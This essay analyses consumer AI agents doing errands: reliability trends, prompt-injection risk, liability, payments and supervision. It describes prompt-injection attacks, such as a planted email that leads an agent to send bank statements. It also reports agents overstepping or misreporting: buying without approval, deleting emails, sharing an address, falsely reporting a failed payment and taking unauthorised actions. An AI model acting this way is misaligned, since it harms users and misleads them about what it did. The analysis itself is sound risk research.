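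METR's expectation is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence tends to suggest slower growth at high reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured a slow rise in reliability, which also suggests this.

### How far software results apply to errands

The tasks behind these trends mostly involve writing and fixing code, which agents do unusually well. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons for maths were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

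If computer-use horizons were still 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, an agent with a 16-hour software horizon would have a computer-use horizon of 10 to 24 minutes, and one that manages a working week of programming would reach 24 minutes to an hour. These figures are for 50% success, and they are at least compatible with the finding that the best agents complete roughly half of the everyday online tasks in researchers' tests. The gap equals five to seven doublings, so computer use would trail software by about two years at the rate since 2023.

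The gap has probably narrowed. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra failed a fifth less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about half as long. On EverydayBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.5. These comparisons show agents improving quickly at work that resembles errands, though failure rates remain far above 1%. They don't give a doubling time, because the tests don't relate success to how long each task takes a person.

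Agents can also avoid reading a screen. If a shop lets an agent send an order directly to its systems, or if the software running the agent gives it the page's text instead of a picture, the errand becomes more like the software tasks that agents do best. An airline's seat map, though, is harder to replace with text than a shopping list.

Errands are also messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and rarely involve other people. METR reports that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but a request to book "something near the wedding, not too early" is still messier than a request to fix a program that comes with a test showing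 when it works.

Much of the recent progress has been on work that a computer can check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are much weaker at tasks that need strategic judgement. The November update found the same split. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

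Software can check whether an agent got most steps in an errand right, which makes them easier to train on. Choosing a hotel that the user's mother will like is closer to a judgement task, with no set of correct answers to train on. Agents should therefore improve faster at repeat orders and form-filling than at errands that depend on taste.

The length of an errand may not predict its difficulty well either. On SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded, even though higher-priced jobs should take longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Many errands take between two and 30 minutes. An agent that can do the two-minute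 errands may need only a little more ability to do the half-hour ones, so its time horizon could jump from two minutes to 30 without much real progress. For the same reason, splitting a half-hour errand into five-minute pieces may do little to make each piece more reliable.

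## What goes wrong on the open web, and who bears the loss?

If an agent buys the wrong thing, its user usually bears the loss unless the shop takes the item back. Card protections mostly cover unauthorized purchases by someone else and goods that never arrived or weren't as promised, so they generally don't cover a wrong choice by the user's own agent. On the open web, strangers can also write text that tricks an agent into working against its user, a danger that ordinary error rates don't include. OpenAI concedes that nobody may ever completely prevent this.

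### Instructions from strangers

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page or message and that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the page as text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". An agent reads a page to decide what to do next, so words on the page can change what it does, whereas they can't make an ordinary browser open someone's email.

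OpenAI gives two household examples. In one, an attacker's text leads an agent to recommend a worse apartment than the user could have had. In the other, a busy user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. An email from an attacker contains false information that leads the agent to look for bank statements in the mailbox and send them to him. The attacker needs no password, because the user has already given the agent access to her mail.

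Crude attacks tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and software can learn to spot those. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that con artists play on people. An email saying that the accountant needs last month's statements by noon contains no suspicious command, so to refuse it the agent has to work out that the accountant didn't send it.

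An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker, who looks for its weaknesses and targets them instead of leaving errors to chance.

### How often do attacks work?

OpenAI tested how well its GPT-5.6 models, which came out in June 2026 and are no longer its newest, resist attacks. Few attacks worked when the tester typed them into the chat, but more did when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent running errands is exposed to the second kind. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, Sol, the largest of the three models, scored a perfect 1.000 for attacks through connectors (ready-made links to services such as email) and 0.910 for attacks through function calling (the general way a model operates other software).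 If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9% of the function-calling attacks got through.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser agent, tested against an automated attacker that adapted its methods. It wrote that even this rate was a meaningful risk. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show whose agent is safer.

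A determined attacker's chance of success can be higher than either figure implies, because he can try many attacks. If he writes ten, each with an independent 9% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰). He can test them on his own copy of the agent, where failure does him no harm, and publish only the one that works. That attack's success rate could be close to 100% until the developer blocks it. It would also threaten everyone who uses the agent at the same time, whereas ordinary slips are spread out over users and weeks.

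Developers can search for weak spots too. OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, and after it found a new class of attacks, the company trained a new model to resist them and strengthened other safeguards in its Atlas browser. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company is optimistic about reducing the risk over time but acknowledges that such attacks may never disappear. OpenAI hopes users will eventually be able to trust its browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. That is a sensible goal, but an agent that met it could still be fooled occasionally, as such colleagues are.

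### From one page to a year

The yearly risk also depends on how often an agent meets an attack at all, which test scores leave out. Suppose a woman hands over ten errands a week, and on each one the agent reads ten pages or messages that strangers could have written. That makes 5,200 a year. If a share e of them contain an attack and a share s of those attacks succeed, then:

chance of at least one successful attack in a year = 1 − (1 − e × s)^5200

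| Pages that contain an attack | 9% of attacks succeed | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

With a 9% success rate, her risk could be anything from negligible to more than one in three, depending on a number that is largely guesswork. Some evidence suggests that attacks on shoppers have been rare so far. Amazon went to court to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity out of its store, partly on security grounds. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security evidence weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. I don't expect attacks to stay rare, because every additional agent with a payment card makes them more profitable.

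The risk also varies by errand, and she has some control over it. An agent that repeats last week's grocery order reads mostly the shop's own pages. One that answers email, haggles with buyers or compares products by their customer reviews reads almost entirely what strangers wrote, even when the reviews are on a reputable site. OpenAI advises users to give an agent specific instructions rather than broad access and a vague request. If the agent booking her flight can't open her bank statements, no text on an airline's site can make it send them.

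The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If she had a 4.6% chance each year of losing $2,000 to an attack, she would lose a little over $90 a year on average. That is more than the $78 a year she'd lose to failed grocery orders with an agent that gets 90% of them right.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

In most of the consumer incidents reported so far, the agent went wrong on its own. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen and had them delivered, for a total of $31.43, although it was supposed to ask before buying anything.

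A costlier case followed in September 2026, when a journalist at *The Information* used Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of his article, reports that Muse displayed an error message stating that the payment had failed and his card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When he showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number, but it had made two bookings for the same stay. The hotel's staff cancelled one, which saved him $408 plus taxes and fees.

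An approval screen wouldn't have helped him much, because he did want the room. The failure came after the payment, a stage ClawBench leaves out. He noticed because he was looking at his card statement. A user who had delegated the trip and forgotten about it might have paid for both rooms.

In a more worrying case, though one that cost nobody any money, Muse gave out its user's address on Facebook Marketplace. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer selling a keyboard, had let Muse handle messages from buyers and had given it his address as the pickup point, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. Muse accepted a lower offer, sent the buyer the address and, when the buyer messaged from outside the building in Toronto, replied "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer, who had brought his wife and daughter, didn't know he'd been dealing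 with software. Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he got friends to test it, it shared the address again.

Meta was investigating the incident in late September. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, notes that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission it already had. That uncertainty is a large part of the problem, because "handle the buyers" could reasonably include telling a buyer where to go, and most people wouldn't think to add "but ask me first". Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treats the case as a question of how much access agents should have.

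The best-known OpenClaw case is still from February 2026, when it deleted messages from Summer Yue's email inbox. Dots don't seem to have produced a comparable public case, but they only reached OpenAI's $20 subscribers on December 2. These cases don't give a failure rate, because successful errands rarely get reported. One test finding suggests that such overreach won't simply fade as models improve. According to NeuralTrust's account of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that users hadn't authorised more often than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence, which presumably also helps an agent finish more errands.

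### Who pays for the wrong ticket?

Her first step is to contact the shop. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, recommends this in *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, and suggests going to the card company only if the seller won't fix the problem. The card company can sometimes reverse the charge (a chargeback). But NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?* warns that if the buyer made the mistake, working with the merchant may be the only option.

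Who bears the loss depends largely on whether an agent's mistake counts as the buyer's. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, thinks banks treat it that way. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* he compares giving an agent permission to authorising the purchase, which leaves the user responsible for what it buys. His company sells a remedy, so he has a commercial interest in the issue, but the law mostly supports his view. Monica Eaton of Chargebacks911, a firm that handles such disputes, describes the gap this leaves in *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?*: "The card wasn't stolen. The merchant didn't make a mistake."

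Regulation E is the main US rule for debit cards and bank transfers. It limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days of finding out, and to $500 if she takes longer. If she ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days, she can lose everything a thief takes after that. A transfer is unauthorised only if someone else started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. If she gave that person her card, the protection doesn't apply until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments.

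Under this rule, she bears the loss whether a court treats the agent as a tool, which means she started the transfer herself, or as a helper to whom she gave her card, which means the exception for helpers applies. The rules for credit cards cap her liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't cover use by people who act with her authority either. The rules also let her dispute charges for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but an airline that sells a July ticket to an agent that asked for one has delivered what it agreed to.

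A hijacked agent is a harder case. The CFPB has treated a transfer as unauthorised when a thief tricks a customer into revealing her login and then uses it himself, but a transfer usually counts as authorised if the thief persuades her to send the money herself. A transfer by an agent that obeys a planted message has elements of both, and no court or regulator seems to have decided how to treat it. Nor does any seem to have decided whether a payment is authorised when an agent spends $600 after its user told it to stop at $400.

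People who don't check their agent's purchases can also miss the deadline for disputing a charge. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, tells people to dispute a charge within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. If an agent books a June flight in February, that deadline can pass before the traveler gets to the airport.

US law already has rules for "electronic agents", though they were written with simpler software in mind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The Act also lets someone cancel a purchase she made in error, but only if she was dealing with the seller's software and it gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also report the error promptly and return what she received. This protects a person who mistypes an order on a shop's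 website, but it doesn't clearly cover someone whose own software mistypes the order. Most checkouts also show a review page, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the mistake. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky", which seems fair.

### Is it different in Europe?

Shoppers in the EU and the UK have a right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can return the wrong shampoo whether the mistake was a person's or a program's. The right doesn't cover air tickets, hotel rooms booked for particular dates, or food that spoils quickly.

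EU and UK payment rules, like American ones, treat authorised and unauthorised payments differently. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment, less up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK in some cases, but a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she and the bank agreed. Nobody has settled whether giving an agent general permission counts as consent to each purchase. Banks in both places must usually confirm an online payment with the customer, for instance through an app, with exceptions for small and some repeated payments. That prevents some mistakes, but it often stops an agent from finishing an errand unsupervised. In the UK, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for most purchases between £100 and £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misled the buyer.

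New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product. They apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A user could claim compensation under them if an agent destroyed her family photos, but not for a purely financial loss, such as the price of a useless ticket.

### What the companies promise

Users can't count on the company that makes the agent to cover the loss from a wrong booking. OpenAI's and Meta's general terms for US users in 2025 capped each company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid it over the previous year. That comes to $240 for someone who has paid for OpenAI's $20 monthly subscription for a year, and $100 for most users of Meta's Muse, who pay nothing. Neither amount would cover the $400 flight. Terms for a particular product can promise more, and consumer law in some places overrides such limits.

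The approval step also affects who pays. OpenAI's payment feature lets the user check the final basket before she confirms, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). If she misses a wrong date and confirms, she'll find it hard to argue later that the agent acted without her permission.

In November 2026, Kiplinger described American Express as the only card company offering protection against an agent's incorrect purchases. If other card companies did the same, users could reasonably accept a lower success rate before they stopped checking their agents' purchases.

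### Payment systems built for agents

A bank can't easily tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief entered a card number. JPMorgan Chase has begun blocking agents that shop with card details their users gave them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Newer systems are meant to help banks and shops tell who or what is paying. Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes in 2025 that let sellers recognise an approved agent.

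Other systems record what the user wanted. American Express is developing one that checks an agent's purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the payment goes through, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses digitally signed statements called mandates. Before leaving the agent to work alone, the user signs a mandate that states what it may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The shop and the bank can use the signature to verify that the user approved that wording and that nobody has changed it since, then compare the order with the mandate.

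Each of these tools prevents different losses:

| Loss | Spending limit | One-time card number | Signed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake shop takes $1,000 | Reduces it | Prevents later charges only | Prevent it if they name a price or approved shops |
| A thief steals card details from a shop | Reduces it | Prevents it | Prevent it if every payment needs them |
| The agent books a hotel twice | Prevents it if both rooms exceed the limit | Prevents it if the number works only once | Prevent it if they allow one booking |
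| The agent buys a ticket for the wrong month | No effect | No effect | Prevent it if they give the right date |
| The agent tells a stranger the user's address | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The signed conditions are the most useful of the three for the flight, provided they are right. Most people won't write them by hand, so the agent will probably turn "get me to the wedding" into a date, an airport and a price, and ask the user to sign. If it writes July instead of June and she signs without reading, the system will approve the wrong ticket. She'll also be worse off in a dispute, because the record shows that she asked for July. If the conditions say June and the agent buys a ticket for July anyway, the record is strong evidence that it went beyond what she allowed. But the record doesn't determine whether the shop, the bank or the agent's maker should refund her, unless they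 have agreed on that beforehand.

A cheaper precaution, which needs no new system, is a separate bank account with a small balance for the agent to spend, a suggestion from Painter that Kiplinger reports. This limits the loss to the balance, but the FTC points out that US law protects credit cards better than debit cards. A credit card number with a low limit would both cap the loss and provide the stronger legal protection, if the bank lets the agent use it.

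### Can a shop refuse an agent?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Amazon argued that the assistant broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law, because it entered accounts with customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

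On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's site and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The appeals court put that order on hold and then, on August 4, threw it out. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges therefore decided that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. They were also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because it could have made ordinary shoppers criminals for helping the agent get in. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

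The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws, and the case continues. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Their reasoning may not protect the new personal agents, because a Dot works on a computer in OpenAI's cloud, and that computer connects to the shop instead of the user's own. No court appears to have ruled on that arrangement.

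Amazon has since turned to contract law. On September 20 it began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon's objections to Muse include that it doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer, and *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's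 and OpenAI's agents too.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a delivery app is a business with its own customers, and Perplexity would answer that its assistant is more like a browser that fills in an address. Trade groups for American retailers and airlines both filed briefs in the appeal, so an agent booking a flight may run into the same dispute as one buying shampoo.

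Until the courts settle the contract argument, the user is in an awkward position, because she is the one who accepted the shop's terms. A shop that forbids agents may also be less willing to refund an agent's mistake, and for most wrong purchases she can expect a refund only from the shop.

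## What do people already delegate, and how closely do they watch?

Millions of people now hand errands to AI agents, most often shopping. But Muse and Dots both make the user approve every purchase, so the adoption figures are little evidence that people leave agents unchecked. The best evidence on how closely people watch comes from programmers. The most experienced ones switch off approvals in over 40% of their sessions, about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

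### From an account to an unsupervised errand

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse since its September 8 launch. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it daily and that the average purchase is over $200. *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a Chinese summary of the same call by 华尔街见闻, adds that more than a quarter of users order things through it.

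Three weeks earlier, the app had 5 million downloads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives two different weekly user figures from Meta's internal data. The last two rows of this table convert the proportions Zuckerberg gave into numbers of people.

| What people did | How many | When |
|---|---|---|
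| Downloaded the app | 5 million | About October 1 |
| Used Muse in some way that week | Over 4 million | About October 1 |
| Gave it at least one instruction that week | Over 3 million | About October 1 |
| Set up an account | Over 10 million | By October 21 |
| Use it every day | About 2.5 million | October 21 |
| Order things through it | Over 2.5 million | October 21 |

In one week, about a million people used Muse without asking it for anything. Muse sends unprompted reminders and suggestions, so reading those presumably counts as use.

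Zuckerberg also said that Muse was at more than twice the level where Threads, Meta's text-posting app, had started. 华尔街见闻 takes him to mean retention, the share of people who keep coming back, which is more plausible than the number of accounts. He can't have meant accounts, because Threads passed 100 million within days of its launch in 2023.

The shopping figure is the most impressive. If 2.5 million people each bought one item at an average of $200, they spent half a billion dollars through Muse in six weeks. Meta has an interest in telling investors about these purchases because it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete. Still, many people evidently trust an agent to fill a shopping basket.

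Some buyers surely approved their purchases without reading the details, but a count of purchases doesn't show how many. How often users reject a purchase that Muse proposes would be a more useful measure.

It is too early to say much about Dots. OpenAI opened them to its $20 subscribers on December 2, and people who use them in the first few days are probably just trying them out. The number of ChatGPT subscribers doesn't show how many people use Dots, since a subscriber may never set one up.

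### What people hand over

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of a consumer agent, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser and its built-in assistant. Personal matters made up 55% of the requests, work 30% and education 16%. In a finer breakdown, the two largest groups of tasks were coursework and shopping for goods, which together made up 22%.

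The ten most common of 90 kinds of task made up 55% of requests. Yang and colleagues also found that people tend to stick with the same uses in the short term and drift towards more intellectual topics over time. That drift is a little surprising if one expects people to start with research and move on to errands as their trust grows, but it may only mean that agents save them the most effort on research.

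Comet asks for less approval than most agents did at the time. Once the user starts a task, it carries on by itself, whereas OpenAI's 2025 agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). So two people who trust agents equally could supervise them very differently because they installed different software. A Comet user can still watch, since the assistant works in her own browser. The 55% also isn't a measure of errands, because the data include requests to summarise a page as well as requests to buy shoes.

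Later work on Perplexity's products has the same limitation. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied Computer, a more independent agent. Jeremy Yang's summary of the study defines autonomy as how long the product can run with minimal human intervention. This definition doesn't cover how closely users check the results. A user may let an agent run for an hour without help and then go through its work line by line.

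The people in these studies aren't typical shoppers either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools developers built for agents, notes that Comet's users work mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, that people in richer countries use agents more, and that most of the research covers American platforms. It also found little evidence on how much agents act in the world rather than read and reason.

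In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated almost a million individual actions by agents that companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. It scored each action for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Restaurant reservations scored 3 or 4 for autonomy, because the agents were following explicit instructions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. People seem happy to let an agent remind colleagues about a meeting on its own, as one would expect if they give up control first where mistakes do little harm.

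About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The second figure is less reassuring for errands, because nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. If one of the 40 steps in booking a flight is irreversible, the share for that errand is 2.5%.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

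The same study has the best data on how supervision changes with practice. The data come from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and a typical session has about four. If interruptions are independent across turns, a beginner interrupts at least once in about 19% of sessions and an experienced user in about 31%.

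Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that many interruptions don't come from vigilance. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

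Part of the rise from 20% to 40% could also reflect who keeps using the tool. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off approvals from the start. Another part of the rise is probably people changing a default that never suited them.

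Errands give people much less practice with agents than programming does. A woman who uses an agent only for her weekly groceries would need more than 14 years to reach 750 orders. With ten errands a week, she would need about a year and a half. She'd also have trouble supervising the way programmers do, because she would have to watch the agent to know when to interrupt it, and the point of running an agent in the cloud is that she can close the app.

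People keep more control over goals than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An errand such as booking a flight would probably divide similarly, with the traveller choosing the day and budget and the agent choosing the website. But the "how" also includes the fare conditions and the length of the layover, which the traveller may care about a good deal.

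Expertise, here meaning knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill, affected how much people delegated and how well they coped with problems. One message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. By this definition, most people are experts on their own groceries and novices on their own tax returns, so they are likely to be worst at supervising the errand where a mistake costs the most.

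### Do people stop reading?

High approval rates don't show whether people read an agent's requests before approving them, though they are the usual evidence that people don't. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives a rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Kiro's is 97.1%.

People also supervise agents less closely as tasks get more complex. Among agents built on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

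The more direct evidence concerns what people fail to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used them to list 23 ways an agent can fail its user, such as exceeding its authority or misreporting what it did. They then showed 73 experienced users concrete examples of these failures and asked how often each had happened to them, how bad it was, and how easily they would notice it.

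The failures people rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. This comparison is partly circular, because people who suffered a failure and missed it will report that it never happened to them, so the difference may not mean that a bad experience teaches users where to look.

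That circularity could matter most for privacy. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest participants had experienced, while many had seen an agent waste time and money without making progress. Users can easily notice a stalled agent, but they usually get no sign that an agent has passed on their home address, so a low reported rate is weak evidence that this rarely happens.

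Of the Reddit posts, 4,367, or 2.7%, described one of these failures. This share doesn't measure how often these failures happen, because people post about whatever they like and the software that classified the posts missed about a third of the failures. Most of the posts came from groups interested in coding or in running models at home. Mittal and colleagues looked for groups devoted to administrative work and found only inactive ones with fewer than 100 members.

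Some users watch the agent the whole time. In one of the posts, as the researchers paraphrase it, a user complains that babysitting the agent takes several times longer than doing the job oneself.

### What people say they would allow

There doesn't seem to be a solid 2026 estimate, from a source without a commercial interest, of how many people would let an agent spend their money without asking. The closest survey is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which measures willingness to delegate in 45 situations across nine areas of life, including travel, household activities, and financial and consumer services. It also covers trust, privacy concerns, expected savings and previous experience with AI, so it's possible to see which of these are associated with willingness to delegate.

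Many respondents to a survey like this will be imagining something they've never tried. For jobs such as booking travel or managing subscriptions, the researchers had to work from demonstrations of agents, because records of how people use AI didn't yet show such actions. One respondent may agree to let an agent manage her subscriptions because she assumes it will ask before cancelling anything, while another may refuse because she pictures it emptying her account.

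What people say they would delegate is likely to change as they use agents, if errands are anything like coding, where users gradually approved fewer actions by hand over hundreds of sessions. It may be better to ask people how much they would let an agent spend without checking with them. A user could answer $30 on groceries and nothing on flights, and researchers could compare her answer with the limit she sets on a real agent.

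The same person may trust an agent with some tasks but not others. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Radochia, 2026), a technology writer describes having both agents search eBay several times a day and scan his email. He spent a few dollars on things Muse recommended, and it planned hotels and stops for a drive to Florida. But he didn't yet trust it to complete the bookings, so he used the links it gave him. This division roughly matches the break-even calculation, which favours letting the agent search and having a person make the expensive commitment.

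In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff recounts letting Muse find an important email he had missed and draft a reply. He edited the draft with Muse, then had it send the reply. His worry was about giving Muse his data in the first place.

Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and others in which users often regretted delegating when the agent went beyond what they had meant to authorise, even though they rated the result as successful. For example, people might stop using an agent that found them a cheaper flight by reading their private messages, even if it passed every test.

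### Does popularity show that agents are reliable?

Millions of people probably wouldn't shop through Muse if it failed most of the time, but their use of it doesn't show that it succeeds anywhere near 99% of the time.

If an agent gets 90% of purchases right and 2.5 million people each use it for three purchases, about 1.8 million of them (0.9³, or 73%) will have no trouble and may tell their friends that it works.

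When a person stops checking an agent's work, this shows that she thinks it is highly reliable only if the errand is expensive. For a $5 phone cable, with a $1 check and no repair cost, skipping the check makes sense if she believes the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, so she may well think it botches one order in six. For a $200 purchase that she'd lose entirely if she missed an error, with a $2.50 check and a $10 repair, the threshold is 98.7%. Unchecked $200 purchases would therefore be real evidence that people are confident in the agent, but not that their confidence is justified.

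A free agent makes delegating an errand more attractive, but it doesn't affect the choice of whether to check on the agent, because the user pays the same either way. Muse's price therefore helps explain its 10 million accounts, but it can't explain unsupervised use. Radochia found his Dot more versatile but decided to stay with Muse for now. He admits that the price of Dots, $100 a month when he wrote in November, skewed his view.

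Checking an agent's work afterwards can't restore someone's privacy once the agent has read her inbox. By the earlier figures, delegating the groceries saves at most $9 an order, so a person who would pay more than that to keep an AI company out of her accounts should refuse even a perfect agent for a single order. But she only has to give access once, so the objection weakens if she has many errands to delegate. A low rate of delegation could therefore mean that people distrust the company, or that they have too few errands to make giving access worthwhile.

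People also use the same agent to very different extents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines how individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Individual users have often made it only a limited part of their work. OpenAI's staff can use it without limits and share what they learn, and the study treats them as an early example of how people use the agent when they face few obstacles. The groups also do different tasks, but the model alone can't explain the gap in use, because they all have the same product.

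Some evidence links trust to ability. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But across all users, the longest stretches of unsupervised work (the top one in a thousand turns) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people gave the agent less freedom than it could handle. However, the chart shows a seven-day average and users don't all switch models on the same day, which may hide some jumps. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

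### Telling the explanations apart

What people do after a failure would be more informative than how many of them signed up. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Why people delegate or hold back | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap | Keep skipping checks after a failure, but go on checking expensive errands |
| They underestimate the risk | Start checking again once they learn how often the agent fails |
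| The agent is free | Leave when it starts to cost money, whatever its success rate |
| They worry about privacy | Stay away even when shown a high success rate, but try an agent that needs less access |

People who repeatedly delegate errands without checking the results will miss many failures, so they may keep delegating only because they don't know about them. Researchers could test this by auditing a random sample of finished errands, with the users' permission, and telling only half of the users about the mistakes. If the informed users went back to checking, the others had been underestimating the risk. If the informed users carried on as before, the mistakes probably didn't matter much to them.

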